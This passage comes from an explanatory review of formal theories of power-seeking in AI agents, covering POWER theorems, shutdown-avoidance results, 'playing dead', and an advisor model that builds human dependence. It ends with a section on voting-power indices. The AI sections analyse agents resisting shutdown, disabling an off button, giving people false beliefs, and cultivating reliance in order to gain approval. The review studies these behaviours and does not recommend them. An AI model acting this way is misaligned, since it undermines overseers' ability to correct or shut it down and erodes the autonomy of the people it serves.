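In an appendix, Turner and colleagues drop the assumption of optimality and calculate POWER from the best plan the agent knows about, rather than the best plan there is. They use the example of a lottery. Anyone who buys a ticket could pick the winning one, but it would be odd to say that they have the power to win.

In their example, an agent goes left or right and then chooses among a huge number of actions. On the left, half of the actions lead to one final state and half to another. On the right, almost every action leads to the same final state, but one action leads to a second state and another to a third. An agent that learns by trial and error will soon find both states on the left, but will almost certainly never find the two rare actions on the right. If rewards are independent and uniform between 0 and 1, and the discount factor approaches 1, the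 agent's power on each side is as follows.

| What the agent knows | Power on the left | Power on the right |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing, so it acts at random | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Everything except the two rare actions | 2/3 | 1/2 |
| Everything | 2/3 | 3/4 |

The second agent is better off on the left, although the right has more POWER in the original sense. A forecaster therefore can't tell from a map of the environment which way a real agent will go.

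### Mistakes made after gaining power

Agents also make mistakes with options they know about. In the earlier choice between a position that offers A or B and a larger one that offers A, B or C, suppose there is no penalty for taking the larger position. An optimal agent whose utilities are drawn independently and uniformly at random has a 2/3 chance of choosing it. If the agent picks a position at random 10% of the time, that chance falls only to 65%.

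Later mistakes weaken the result more. Suppose the agent knows that, once it has a menu, it will pick at random with probability e. Agents that like C best still choose the larger position. Agents that like C least now avoid the larger position, because they might pick C by accident. Those that rank C second choose the larger position only if C is closer in value to their favourite than to their least favourite, which is true half the time. The probability of choosing the larger position is therefore 1/3 + 1/6 = 1/2 for any e between 0 and 1, so even an expected error rate of one in a million completely removes the tendency to choose it.

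The two booking offices do not have this problem. A traveller who asks for a random city gets each city with equal probability from either office, so the better office keeps its advantage as long as the traveller sometimes asks for the right city. More generally, if every agent gains at least m from the larger position, every agent will still choose it when the error rate e is below m/(1 + m), whatever form the mistakes take. If m is 0.15, this holds for error rates up to 13%.

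### Decision rules that can be redirected

*Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) replaces optimality with a weaker condition called retargetability. Roughly, a decision rule is retargetable if changing one of its settings, such as the agent's goal, can redirect its choices from one group of outcomes to another.

In their example, a ghost kills Pac-Man if he goes left, and he can reach an apple or a cherry if he goes right. Suppose the three outcomes have utilities of 10, 5 and 0 in some order, and Pac-Man picks the best.

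1. If the ghost is worth 10, the apple 5 and the cherry 0, Pac-Man chooses the ghost.
2. Swapping the ghost's utility with the apple's makes him choose the apple. Swapping it with the cherry's makes him choose the cherry.
3. The only other assignment that favours the ghost gives the apple 0 and the cherry 5. The same two swaps produce two more assignments that favour fruit.
4. These four assignments are all different, so twice as many favour survival as favour death.

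The general theorem has the same structure. Suppose that for every setting on which the agent favours group A over group B, each of n different changes would make it favour B. Suppose also that the changed settings are all permissible and that no two changes ever lead to the same setting. Then the agent favours B over A on at least n times as many settings as it favours A over B.

Many decision rules meet this condition, and the table gives Pac-Man's chance of survival under four of them. A Boltzmann rule picks better outcomes with exponentially higher probability. A satisficer picks at random among outcomes that are good enough, which here means worth at least 3.

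| Decision rule | Ghost worth 10 | Ghost worth 5 | Ghost worth 0 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pick the best | 0% | 100% | 100% | 66.7% |
| Pick the worst | 100% | 100% | 0% | 66.7% |
| Boltzmann | 0.7% | 99.3% | almost 100% | 66.7% |
| Satisfice | 50% | 50% | 100% | 66.7% |

Turner and Tadepalli also cover agents that follow any rule that depends only on the expected utilities of the options, such as drawing a few options at random and taking the best, or picking at random from the top few per cent. As in the earlier theorems, the larger group of options must contain n copies of the smaller one, and the swaps must leave the full menu unchanged. An agent that walks into the ghost whatever its settings is not retargetable.

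This makes the result more robust, because it still holds when the assumption of optimality is varied. But the last column is the same for every rule, including the one that picks the worst outcome. If each utility is assigned to each outcome equally often, a rule that depends only on utilities must choose each of the three outcomes a third of the time. Pac-Man survives more often than not because two of the three outcomes involve survival, not because he is good at getting what he wants.

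The theorem also leaves out ties, and in four of the six assignments the satisficer is as likely to die as to survive. Turner and Tadepalli further suggest that if a learning procedure converges on a rule with this tendency, then under mild conditions the procedure will have the tendency after a finite time. Those conditions have to exclude ties, because a learner that gets closer and closer to an even chance of the ghost or the fruit, but always slightly favours the ghost, never acquires the tendency.

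### Skill and retargetability in *Montezuma's Revenge*

Turner and Tadepalli apply their theorem to *Montezuma's Revenge*, an Atari game in which the player explores a temple full of traps. Rewards are so rare that learning algorithms struggled with the game for years.

The theorem predicts survival only for agents that choose among final outcomes. Suppose the player can start by moving up, down, left or right, or by jumping, and will die unless it goes down the ladder. Among agents whose goals concern the first move itself, at least four times as many favour some other move as favour going down, so these agents will usually die. Agents with goals about where they end up will usually go down. The difference is like that between turning a steering wheel at random and driving to a random destination.

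After 1,000 steps, far more screens are possible outside the first room than inside it, so leaving is better for most goals about the final screen. Whether a trained agent leaves depends on the training algorithm. DQN, an algorithm from 2015, never learns to leave the first room, so changing its rewards can't redirect it to the others. An algorithm that can explore three more rooms can train an agent to fetch either the key in the first room or a sword outside it. If the agent stays in the first room with the key, the reward for the key must be higher than the reward for the sword, and swapping the two rewards would make the agent leave. Go-Explore, a later algorithm that explores far more thoroughly, can probably be redirected to much more of the level.

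Turner and Tadepalli speculate that better training methods are generally more retargetable, since a useful method can train agents for many different tasks. If so, the fact that weak agents don't seek power is little evidence about whether stronger ones would. But retargetability means only that a training method can produce power-seeking agents, and doesn't establish how often developers would choose a reward that leads to power-seeking.

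### Goals that training leaves open

Developers reward behaviour they want rather than picking goals at random, and this rules out many goals. *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (Krakovna and Kramar, 2023) studies the goals that remain.

The training-compatible goal set is all the reward functions for which the trained agent's behaviour is optimal in every training state. In the game CoinRun, for example, researchers trained an agent on levels where the coin was always at the far end, so both "reach the coin" and "reach the end" fit the training perfectly. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent ignored it and ran to the end.

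Suppose the agent now enters a new state where it can shut down or carry on, and from which it can't return to any state it visited in training. No reward is negative. Shutdown gives a reward q once, and another new state, to which the agent can keep returning, gives a reward r on each visit. Let V be the number of visits the agent can make to that state, with later visits discounted. V is greater than 1 if the agent is patient enough.

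1. If the agent prefers shutdown, q is greater than rV, and therefore greater than r.
2. Swap the two rewards. Returning to the other state is now worth qV, and shutdown is worth only r, so the agent carries on.
3. Neither state occurred in training, so the new goal is still compatible with it.
4. If there are n states like this, each goal that favours shutdown yields n different goals that favour carrying on.

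Excluding goals on which the agent is indifferent, at least n/(n + 1) of the goals in the set therefore lead it to avoid shutdown. That is 91% for ten such states and 99.9% for a thousand. A state counts towards n only if the agent is patient enough to travel to it. If the agent can stay there, the state can be up to 22 steps away when the discount factor is 0.9, and up to 459 when it is 0.99.

The proof depends heavily on rewards not being negative, because an agent that keeps running collects a reward at every step, while one that shuts down collects only one. For example, suppose agents have ten resting places one step away, independent and uniform rewards, and a discount factor of 0.99. Virtually all of them keep running if the rewards lie between 0 and 1, but about 95% shut down if the rewards lie between −1 and 0, because a single negative reward is better than an endless series of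 them.

Krakovna and Kramar list this among their simplifying assumptions, along with assuming that the agent learns a goal at all and that training selects it at random from the compatible set. CoinRun gives some reason to doubt random selection. The agent behaved in the new levels much as it had in the old ones, whereas most goals in the set assign rewards to unfamiliar states regardless of what those states resemble. If agents extend their goals by resemblance, their response to shutdown will depend on what shutdown resembles to them, and n/(n + 1) will no longer predict that response.

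### Small changes to the environment

The opposite case is an agent that already accepts shutdown in the environment where its developers tested it. It may do so for a simple reason like the one above. For example, Jarryd Martin, Tom Everitt and Marcus Hutter showed in 2016 that an optimal agent will seek its own death if its rewards are negative while it is alive and zero once it is dead. *Quantifying Stability of Non-Power-Seeking in Artificial Agents* (Gunter, Liokumovich and Krakovna, 2024) examines whether an agent that accepts shutdown in one environment will still do so in a slightly different one.

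They measure similarity with a bisimulation metric. The distance between two states is the largest value, over all the actions available, of

c × (difference in reward) + (1 − c) × (distance between the next states)

where c is a weight between 0 and 1. Since the next state may be uncertain, the last term is the least average distance over which one would have to move probability to turn one distribution of next states into the other. The definition is circular, because the distance between the next states depends on the states after them, but it always has a solution. Two states are close if they give similar rewards and lead to similar futures. Two environments are within distance d of each other if every state in either has a counterpart in the other no more than d away.

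Suppose that in the test environment, every agent whose value is within ε of optimal shuts down in at most N steps on average. Gunter and colleagues prove that if the new environment is close enough to the test environment, every agent within ε/2 of optimal shuts down there in at most N + 1 steps on average, as long as no other state closely resembles shutdown. This is the kind of guarantee that Gibbard and Varian want from an approximation, and it covers agents that are only nearly optimal. However, the distance that counts as close enough depends on the environment and may be extremely small.

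The condition about resemblance is necessary. Suppose the new environment replaces shutdown with a sleeping state, in which the agent can try to wake up at each step, with a one-in-a-thousand chance of success. With a discount factor of 0.9 and rewards between 0 and 1, the distance between the sleeping state and true shutdown can be less than 0.01, out of a maximum of 1. Lowering the chance of waking brings the two environments as close together as one likes, but near-optimal agents always wake up eventually. Gunter and colleagues call this "playing dead", and compare it to how simulated organisms behaved in computational evolution experiments.

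They also suggest that the example demonstrates deception, which is less convincing. In their construction, every route that used to end in shutdown now ends in the sleeping state, so even an agent that wanted to shut down for good could not. The example is better evidence that an off switch can have a fault that tests would hardly detect.

Even when the theorem applies, its guarantee is fairly weak. It allows an agent to resist for a while before shutting down. It also counts any environment as safe if each step carries a one-in-a-million chance of shutdown, because the agent then stops within a million steps on average.

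A second theorem doesn't assume that the agent is optimal or has a reward function. It treats a language model as a fixed rule that turns each input into probabilities for the next piece of text. The states are the model's internal representations of its inputs, and the environment changes when those representations shift or when the inputs that follow are different. Gunter and colleagues prove that a small enough change in this environment can't cause a sudden drop in the probability that the model eventually shuts down, and they calculate how fast that probability can fall. If there is one shutdown state and the model has a 10% chance of entering it at each step, a change of size 0.0001 lowers the probability by at most about 1 percentage point. If the chance is 1% per step, the bound for the same change is above 100 percentage points, so it doesn't limit the drop at all.

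The size of a change is a sum over every state and action, so it may be large for a system with very many possible inputs. Gunter and colleagues admit that their bounds may be too weak to use. They add that a more capable model will be better at telling tests from real use, which moves its representations of the two further apart.

### Is an optimal policy a model of a skilled agent?

All of this work treats real agents as departures from an ideal one. The AI researcher Richard Ngo objected to that starting point in an online exchange with Turner. A skilled agent has limited time and memory, and has to generalise from experience. An optimal policy is more like a cheat sheet that lists the best action for every situation, and nobody could compute one in anything like the real world. Ngo thinks the two are different kinds of thing that look alike only in very simple cases. He compared reasoning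 from optimal policies to drawing conclusions about intelligence from Ned Block's imaginary machine, which holds conversations by looking up a stored reply to everything anyone might say. Ngo also doesn't think people need to understand optimal behaviour before they can make predictions about real agents. For example, someone can know almost nothing about optimal play in *StarCraft* and still predict that AlphaStar, a program that plays it very well, won't take over the world.

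In Norton's terms, Ngo is saying that optimal agents are an idealisation with the wrong properties, just as an infinite cylinder has the wrong properties to stand in for long ellipsoids. Turner replied that it makes sense to solve the easier problem first and then ask which differences from reality matter. Knowing what is optimal can also help rule out some behaviour. A novice can't predict how Garry Kasparov will open a chess game, but can be sure that he won't allow checkmate in two moves. Similarly, if people can see that most goals are easier to achieve without being shut down, a more intelligent agent can see it too.

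Turner's argument works when the advantage of power is easy to see, but the lottery example shows that it may not be. The argument also assumes that the agent has goals of the relevant kind. Ngo doubted that training would reliably produce such an agent, because a neural network that starts with random settings and trains on a random reward would probably get stuck before it developed anything like a goal. He also thought training might be much better at producing agents that follow rules than agents that pursue outcomes.

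Turner later agreed that thinking about optimal policies had been misguided, and called it a serious error not to have listened to Ngo. He still thinks the theorems are informative about the goals that an agent represents internally and uses to choose among its plans. Turner and Tadepalli warn that the reward in training need not become the agent's goal, since its direct effect is only to change the network. Retargetability therefore answers the part of Ngo's objection that concerns optimality, but leaves open which goals training produces.

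### How likely are the relabelled goals?

Thorstad makes this second point against the 2021 theorems, and thinks much of his criticism should extend to the later ones. A claim about most relabellings of an agent's goal is not directly a claim about the agent, which acts on the goal it has. He suggests that the most natural way to connect the two is to say that an agent willing to shut down is lucky to have that goal, because slightly different training could easily have given it one of the many others. He sees no reason to believe this of an agent that is good at learning values and trains in reasonably well-chosen environments.

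Turner and colleagues had already conceded some of this. They count every relabelling equally, but note that some may be more likely than others and that designers usually try to specify a good reward. They argue that designers may still find it hard to specify a reward that doesn't encourage harmful power-seeking. Krakovna and Kramar go further by excluding every goal that conflicts with the agent's behaviour in training, and they still find that a large majority of the remaining goals favour avoiding shutdown.

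A simple calculation shows how much room this leaves for disagreement. Suppose that, for each goal that would lead an agent to accept shutdown, there are n that would lead it to avoid shutdown, but that training is w times as likely to produce any given goal of the first kind as any given goal of the second. The probability that the agent avoids shutdown is then n/(n + w).

| How much training favours each accepting goal (w) | Avoids shutdown if n is 10 | Avoids shutdown if n is 1,000 |
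|---|---|---|
| 1 (no preference) | 91% | 99.9% |
| 20 | 33% | 98% |
| 1,000 | 1% | 50% |

The theorems provide n. Krakovna and Kramar assume that w is 1 for goals that fit the training equally well, while Thorstad in effect expects it to be very large for capable systems. Thorstad accepts that training can go wrong, citing an agent that learned to open chests with keys but later collected keys and ignored the chests. But he notes that many such examples involve very simple systems, and argues that these errors become rarer and smaller as systems train on a wider range of situations. In their proof, Krakovna and Kramar assume nearly the opposite, a situation so new that nothing reachable from it occurred in training. An agent with broader training will meet fewer such situations, but one that gained far more power than it ever had in training might well be in one.

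## What changes when other agents respond?

In a decision tree, other people's behaviour has fixed probabilities. This is harmless when nobody notices what the agent does, but it can mislead when a neighbour watches the agent and responds, because the agent's options then affect what the neighbour does.

### When fewer options bring a better result

Thomas Schelling argued in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) that bargainers can gain by making it impossible for themselves to back down. The other side must then give way or go without a deal.

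Suppose Ana and Ben want to go on holiday together, but Ana prefers Cardiff and Ben prefers Amsterdam. Ben books first and can't change his booking.

| Result | Worth to Ana | Worth to Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Both go to Cardiff | 3 | 2 |
| Both go to Amsterdam | 2 | 3 |
| Ana goes to Cardiff, Ben to Amsterdam | 1 | 1 |
| Ana goes to Amsterdam, Ben to Cardiff | 0 | 0 |

If Ana's ticket is valid for either city, Ben books Amsterdam, because he knows she would rather join him than go to Cardiff alone. Ana gets 2. If she first exchanges her ticket for one valid only for Cardiff, Ben must either join her there or go to Amsterdam alone. He books Cardiff, and Ana gets 3.

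A modeller who treated Ben's booking as a coin toss would instead advise Ana to keep the flexible ticket, which would be worth 2.5 to her on average, compared with 2 for the Cardiff ticket. Exchanging it for the Cardiff ticket works only if Ben knows she has done so. If he doesn't, he books Amsterdam as before, and Ana ends up alone in Cardiff with a payoff of 1. The partner who lost by knowing which bank was sound had the same problem as Ana with her flexible ticket. In both cases, the other player could see an option and expected its owner to use it.

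Ana's case is consistent with Tarsney's propositions. If the modeller includes Ben's actual responses in the tree, the flexible ticket leads either to Amsterdam with Ben or to Cardiff alone, and the Cardiff ticket leads to Cardiff with Ben. Neither set of lotteries contains the other, so the modeller can't rank the tickets by inclusion.

This repair fails when other people respond to the agent's goal. In the earlier example with outcomes A, B and C, the smaller position offers A or B and the larger one offers all three. Suppose a rival ignores agents in the smaller position but finds out what each agent in the larger position wants most and blocks it. Every agent in the larger position then gets its second choice. Agents that like A or B best are better off in the smaller position, and those that like C best get their second choice either way. A random agent therefore chooses the larger position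 with probability 1/6, compared with 2/3 when there is no rival. If the rival succeeds only some of the time, however rarely, the probability is 1/3.

When other agents respond, what an agent can get depends on what it wants, so no single set of lotteries describes the larger position. Tarsney's proofs assume that the set is the same for every goal.

### When does one agent's power reduce another's?

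Tarsney points out that power as he defines it need not be rivalrous, meaning that one person's power need not reduce another's. In his example, some friends ordering a pizza all happen to want mushrooms and green peppers, but they are so deferential that if any one of them suggested something else, the rest would agree. Each of them therefore has absolute power over the pizza.

The friends' deference matters more here than their shared taste. If they all wanted mushrooms and would each refuse anything else, they would all get what they wanted, but none of them could change the order. Tarsney thinks power becomes at least partly rivalrous when people want different things and won't defer to each other, and leaves the exact conditions to future work.

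The answer depends partly on whether power means what an agent can achieve given how others will behave, or what it can achieve whatever they do. Each of the deferential friends has absolute power in the first sense and perhaps none in the second. Power in the second sense is always rivalrous when people want incompatible things. If Ana can guarantee olives with probability a, whatever Ben does, and Ben can guarantee a pizza without olives with probability b, whatever Ana does, then a + b can't be more than 1.

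Cappelen and colleagues note that states with conflicting aims often keep the peace because each fears the damage the other could do, but this deterrence requires roughly comparable power. They also consider a world with many superintelligent systems, some of which share human goals. If the systems bargain, those that share human goals might get resources in proportion to their numbers, and people would survive. If the systems fight, people may do much worse.

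### POWER in games

Stavrianos, working with Alexander Turner, extended POWER to games in which each player's goal is drawn at random. A player's POWER is the best expected reward it could get by changing only its own action, averaged over its possible goals. The other players' strategies are held fixed, so POWER measures a player's power given how the others actually behave.

The main result concerns constant-sum games, in which the players' rewards always add up to the same total, c.

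1. For each goal, a player's best action earns at least as much as the action its strategy actually picks.
2. Averaging over goals and adding up the players, total POWER is at least as large as the total expected reward.
3. The total expected reward is c, so total POWER is at least c.
4. The two totals are equal exactly when no player could do better by changing its action, which means that the strategies are in equilibrium.

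Suppose Ana and Ben each show one side of a coin. Ana wins 1 if the sides match, and Ben wins 1 if they differ.

| How often each shows heads | Ana's POWER | Ben's POWER | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 70% of the time | 0.7 | 0.7 | 1.4 |
| 50% of the time | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |

When both always show heads, Ana is already winning, and Ben could win by switching to tails. Each has the power to win, although they can't both win at once. Stavrianos gives a similar example of two beginners at chess, either of whom could win easily by playing well. As players improve, they make fewer mistakes for each other to exploit, and total POWER falls towards c. Stavrianos concludes that power becomes scarcer as agents become more capable.

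That conclusion is safe only for constant-sum games, where the rewards already make the players rivals. Even in those games, one player can gain POWER without the other losing any, unless they play an equilibrium both before and after the change.

Players who all have the same rewards can have less POWER than they would if the others did everything to help, although Stavrianos suspects that they always have as much. Suppose two drivers each get 1 if both keep left, 0.5 if both keep right, and 0 if they choose different sides. If both habitually keep right, each has a POWER of only 0.5, because neither gains by switching alone.

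### A human and a dominant AI in a maze

In *Instrumental convergence*, Harris and simonsdsuo (2022) measured POWER for two simulated agents in a 31-cell maze. One agent represents a human and the other a powerful AI that learns much faster.

1. The researchers trained the human on many reward functions, while the AI moved at random.
2. They then froze what the human had learned and trained the AI against it, with unrelated rewards of its own.
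3. Finally, they calculated both agents' POWER for every pair of positions in the maze. There were 961 pairs, or 930 when the agents could not share a cell.

The table gives the correlation between the two agents' POWER. A negative correlation means that positions good for one agent tend to be bad for the other.

| Discount factor | Agents can share a cell | Agents block each other |
|---|---|---|
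| 0.1 (short-sighted) | −0.54 | −0.45 |
| 0.99 (far-sighted) | −0.32 | −0.45 |

Blocking made far-sighted agents more opposed but short-sighted agents less so, because short-sighted agents both lost POWER when they stood next to each other. The far-sighted AI had the most POWER where it could trap the human in a dead end. Harris and simonsdsuo noticed that signs of this option appeared fairly suddenly once the discount factor rose above about 0.9, though they describe this evidence as anecdotal.

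In the experiment, agents with unrelated goals are opposed even when they can walk through each other, because each agent's reward depends on where both agents are. The AI therefore has preferences about the human's position as well as its own. If each agent's reward depended only on its own cell, and they could share cells, neither one's POWER would depend on the other's position and the correlation would be exactly zero. The experiment therefore covers only agents that care where the other one is, and not all agents with unrelated goals do.

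The human also never adapts to the trained AI. This may be a fair approximation when the AI learns far faster than the human, but it leaves out most of what people do when someone gets in their way.

In an earlier experiment on a three-by-three grid, the correlation between the agents' POWER was about −0.5 when their rewards were unrelated and 1 when their rewards were identical. It reached zero when the correlation between their rewards was about 0.2, though that figure depends on how the researchers mixed the two kinds of reward.

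### Measuring the power of people who make mistakes

Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, propose a measure of power for people who are not ideal agents. They want AI systems to increase it. For each goal a person might have, such as reaching Cardiff, let V be the probability that the person would achieve it. The person's power, in bits, is then

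W = log₂ (sum of V² over all the possible goals)

A person who can reach any of k goals for certain has log₂ k bits of power, so a free choice between two outcomes gives one bit. Squaring V, the probability of reaching a goal, gives more weight to reliable success. The better booking office, which sends travellers to the right city 80% of the time, gives them log₂ (3 × 0.8²), or 0.94 bits. The careless office, which does so 50% of the time, gives them −0.42 bits.

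Much of the measure's realism comes from how Heitzig and Potham calculate V. They drop several common idealisations:

- People don't always choose the best action. They follow habits and social norms some of the time, and otherwise choose better actions more often than worse ones.
- They have fixed expectations about what others will do, which may be wrong, so their choices need not form an equilibrium.
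- The AI system doesn't know or guess which goal a person has.

When people make mistakes, a longer menu can leave them with less power. Suppose each option fulfils a different goal, and a person is ten times as likely to pick the right option as any particular wrong one.

| Options on the menu | Chance of picking the right one | Power in bits |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 91% | 0.73 |
| 9 | 56% | 1.47 |
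| 50 | 17% | 0.52 |
| 100 | 9% | −0.25 |

The best menu here has nine options. Under inclusion, by contrast, adding options never reduces power.

Heitzig and Potham also give the AI system a reason to limit its own options. In their model, people expect the system to do the worst thing it hasn't ruled out. If the system commits in advance, for instance by labelling its buttons and then acting accordingly, people can plan around it, which gives them more power. Unlike Ana, who gave up an option so that she would get a better holiday, the system gives up options to benefit others.

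In a small test with a simulated human behind a locked door, a robot learned to fetch the key, unlock the door and move out of the way in all five training runs, without knowing where the human wanted to go. The grid had only one human, so the test didn't cover cases where helping one person harms another. For such cases, Heitzig and Potham combine people's power so that taking away someone's last free choice between two options outweighs any gain to a person who already has at least that much choice.

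They acknowledge that a system with this objective might also behave in less welcome ways. It might disable a button that would destroy it, because it could no longer help people once destroyed. It might give people false beliefs about one another if that helped them achieve more of their goals. It might also gain more power than the people it serves, for example by making discoveries that only it can understand.

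The measure still depends on the list of possible goals. If each goal is to reach one particular city, the wish agency gives travellers 0.11 bits and the veto agency gives them −0.42. If each goal is to avoid one particular city, the wish agency gives them 0.94 bits and the veto agency 1.58.

### An advisor whose influence grows

Oberman avoids any such list by using the inclusion ordering. In his model, an advisor can only send messages to a person. The person follows the advisor's recommendation with probability r, called their reliance, and otherwise does what they had planned. For each goal, the person's power is the value they can guarantee whatever the advisor recommends.

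If the advisor can recommend anything the person might do anyway, greater reliance never increases this guarantee, whatever the goal. In Oberman's simplest example, the person gets 1 for a hard but valuable task and 0 for an easy alternative, and would always do the hard task if left alone. An advisor that always recommends the easy task reduces the average to 1 − r, so that is all the person can guarantee. An advisor that always recommends the hard task does no harm, but the guarantee is still 1 − r, because the person couldn't resist if the advice changed.

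Reliance grows with use. In each round the advisor can give its most helpful answer, or a slightly less helpful one that encourages dependence. The second kind closes a fraction g of the gap between current reliance and complete reliance:

new r = r + g(1 − r)

In the full model, reliance also fades with disuse. The advisor's reward is the person's approval, which rises with reliance because people who already trust the advisor question it less. In the numerical example, the discount factor is 0.95, and a message that encourages dependence immediately lowers approval by 0.1. With g at 0.01 and no reliance at the start, the message then adds 0.01 to approval in every later round.

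1. In a session of 15 rounds, such a message in round 1 affects the next 14. Its discounted benefit is 0.01 × (0.95 + 0.95² + … + 0.95¹⁴), or about 0.097. This is less than 0.1, so the best policy is never to encourage dependence.
2. In a session of 16 rounds there is one more term, and the benefit is about 0.102. The best policy now encourages dependence.

The advisor's best policy therefore changes when the session lengthens from 15 to 16 rounds, although its reward and abilities stay the same. The effect is small in a 16-round session, where only one such message is worth sending. That message raises reliance to 1% and gains the advisor about 0.002. The effect can be large if the relationship has no fixed end and the advisor is patient.

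| Advisor's discount factor | Messages that encourage dependence | Reliance when they stop |
|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0 | 0% |
| 0.95 | 64 | 47% |
| 0.99 | 229 | 90% |

Oberman uses the model to compare safeguards. Checking reliance at the start of the relationship doesn't limit the eventual loss, because the advisor's messages later change that reliance. An outside limit on reliance does protect the person's guarantee. In the example, wiping the advisor's memory at least every 15 rounds removes the incentive to build reliance, because each wipe returns it to zero. Neither measure reverses harm the advice has already done.

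The model omits the most obvious defence, which is for the person to use the advice to make a better plan of their own. It also leaves out changes in what the person wants and the loss of skills through disuse. But it clearly shows an agent gaining power without acquiring new actions. The advisor can send the same messages throughout, and its power grows because the person responds to them differently. The result does not rely on randomly drawn goals, since a single reward for approval is enough.

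### Which single-agent results survive?

The inclusion result holds if nobody else notices the larger menu or has a reason to react to it. That is probably true for a shopper who quietly gets a second credit card, but not for a country that builds a missile base. When others do react, agents that would have been indifferent to the extra options may have a reason to avoid them, as in the example of the rival who blocks favourites.

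Interiority can withstand reactions up to a definite size, just as it can withstand a limited price. Suppose other customers resent anyone who uses the better booking office and interfere with its bookings. Every traveller prefers that office by a margin of at least 0.15, so all of them still choose it as long as the interference changes the destination of fewer than 15% of trips. This holds even if the other customers know where each traveller wants to go and always send each victim to the city that victim likes least.

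By definition, other people can hardly change what an agent with near-absolute power brings about. This supports Tarsney's view that the model is most informative about such power. But an agent must first gain that power, and others may resist while they still can. In the earlier example, an agent needed at least a 45% chance of success to gamble on near-absolute power. If resistance lowers its chance from 60% to 40%, the agent won't try, even though the power is as attractive as before.

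## Do measures of power predict what real agents do?

Apart from the experiments on repeated games, the evidence so far has come from proofs, worked examples and simulations. Data on real agents can help test three claims about a measure of power: that it correctly measures influence, that agents with higher scores succeed more often, and that agents choose options that raise their scores. Each claim can be true without the others. For example, a voter may have more influence in one state than in another but never consider moving to gain it.

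### The power of a vote

Lionel Penrose proposed the measure behind the Penrose–Banzhaf index in 1946, and John Banzhaf reinvented it in 1965. *A Priori Voting Power* (Felsenthal and Machover, 2003) explains that a voter's power on this measure is the probability of being decisive, meaning that changing this one vote would change the result. The calculation assumes that each voter independently votes yes or no with equal probability.

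Suppose Ana has three votes on a committee, Ben has two and Carla has one, and a proposal needs four votes to pass.

| Member | Votes | Decisive when | Probability of being decisive | Share of total power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 3 | Ben or Carla (or both) vote yes | 3/4 | 3/5 |
| Ben | 2 | Ana votes yes and Carla votes no | 1/4 | 1/5 |
| Carla | 1 | Ana votes yes and Ben votes no | 1/4 | 1/5 |

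The last column is Banzhaf's version of the index, which divides each probability by the sum of all three. Ben has twice as many votes as Carla but no more power.

From 1958 to 1972, in the Council of Ministers of what is now the European Union, France, Germany and Italy had four votes each, Belgium and the Netherlands had two each, and Luxembourg had one. A proposal needed 12 votes. Luxembourg could be decisive only if the others cast exactly 11 votes in favour, which was impossible because they all had even numbers of votes. If everyone had voted at random, Luxembourg would still have been on the winning side half the time. Penrose's measure excludes this success by luck by defining a voter's power as 2r − 1, where r is the probability of being on the winning side under random voting. Luxembourg's power was therefore zero.

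Like inclusion, this measure does not take into account what the voter wants. It does require an assumption about how everyone else votes, and that assumption can be tested.

### The square-root rule

Suppose citizens elect representatives state by state, and each state's representative casts a block of votes in a larger assembly.

1. If n citizens vote as if by tossing fair coins, a party's share of the vote averages one half, and its standard deviation (the typical distance from the average) is 0.5/√n.
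2. The probability that one citizen's vote decides the state's result is then about 0.8/√n. That is 1 in 125 for 10,000 voters and about 1 in 1,250 for a million.
3. If there are many states and none dominates, the probability that a state's block decides the result in the assembly is roughly proportional to its number of votes, e.
4. A citizen's power is the product of these probabilities, so it is proportional to e/√n.

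If states get votes in proportion to their populations, e/√n grows with √n, so each citizen of a state with 100 times as many voters has ten times as much power. Banzhaf concluded that the US Electoral College gives citizens of large states too much power. Penrose thought that a nation of 400 million people should have only ten times as many votes in an international assembly as a nation of 4 million.

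Gelman, Katz and Bafumi (2004), in *Standard Voting Power Indexes Do Not Work*, tested the assumption behind these conclusions. If each voter decided by an independent coin toss, percentage margins would shrink in proportion to n^−0.5 as the number of voters, n, grew. They fitted a curve c × n^α to the margins in each state in US presidential elections from 1960 to 2000, and the best value of α was −0.16. They did the same for state legislatures, both houses of Congress, and European national elections from 1950 to 1998. In every case α was closer to 0 than to −0.5.

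They took −0.1 as a typical value and estimated that the probability of a decisive vote is proportional to n^−0.9. Each figure in the table is the power of a voter in a large electorate divided by the power of a voter in an electorate a hundredth of the size.

| How the probability of a decisive vote depends on n | Power within the voter's own electorate | Overall power, if seats are proportional to n | Overall power, if seats are proportional to √n |
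|---|---|---|---|
| n^−0.5 (voters as coins) | 0.10 | 10 | 1 |
| n^−0.9 (close to the data) | 0.016 | 1.6 | 0.16 |
| n^−1 (margins unrelated to size) | 0.01 | 1 | 0.10 |

For electorates this different in size, the square-root rule overstates the relative power of voters in the larger one by a factor of about six. A reform based on the rule would give each of them 16% of the power of a voter in the smaller one.

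Gelman and an earlier group of colleagues had also used election forecasts to estimate the probability that a single vote would be decisive in each state, for presidential elections up to 1992. This probability hardly varied with the size of the state, though voters in the smallest states had slightly more power than the rest because every state gets at least three electoral votes.

The rule fails because votes move together. A recession or a scandal can shift millions of votes in the same direction, and a larger electorate doesn't average this out. Suppose forecasters expect a party to get 52% of the vote, with a standard error of 3 percentage points, in both a small state and a large one. The probability that one vote is decisive is then about 10.6/n in each, where n is the number of voters. That is about 1 in 940 for 10,000 voters and 1 in 94,000 for a million.

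Gelman and colleagues confirmed this explanation with a simulation. They adjusted each year's presidential votes so that the parties tied nationally, then shuffled the 435 congressional districts at random among the states. These two steps removed the national, regional and state swings, and the best value of α became −0.494, almost exactly what the square-root rule requires.

### A constitution or a forecast?

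Defenders of the index, such as Felsenthal and Machover, reply that its main purpose is to measure the part of a voter's power that comes from the rules alone, not to forecast votes. They say this is what people need to know when they design a constitution. When governments gave France and Italy equal votes in the Council of Ministers, they made the two countries equal under the rules, much as equality before the law gives people the same rights but not the same success. They did not expect the countries to be equally influential, since diplomacy and political weight also matter.

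Gelman and colleagues agree that a constitution shouldn't depend on temporary political patterns. For example, nobody proposes giving Utah extra electoral votes because its politics are far from the national middle. But they think a rule for allocating votes should suit real elections on average. They also point out that treating all voters equally doesn't require assuming that all combinations of votes are equally likely.

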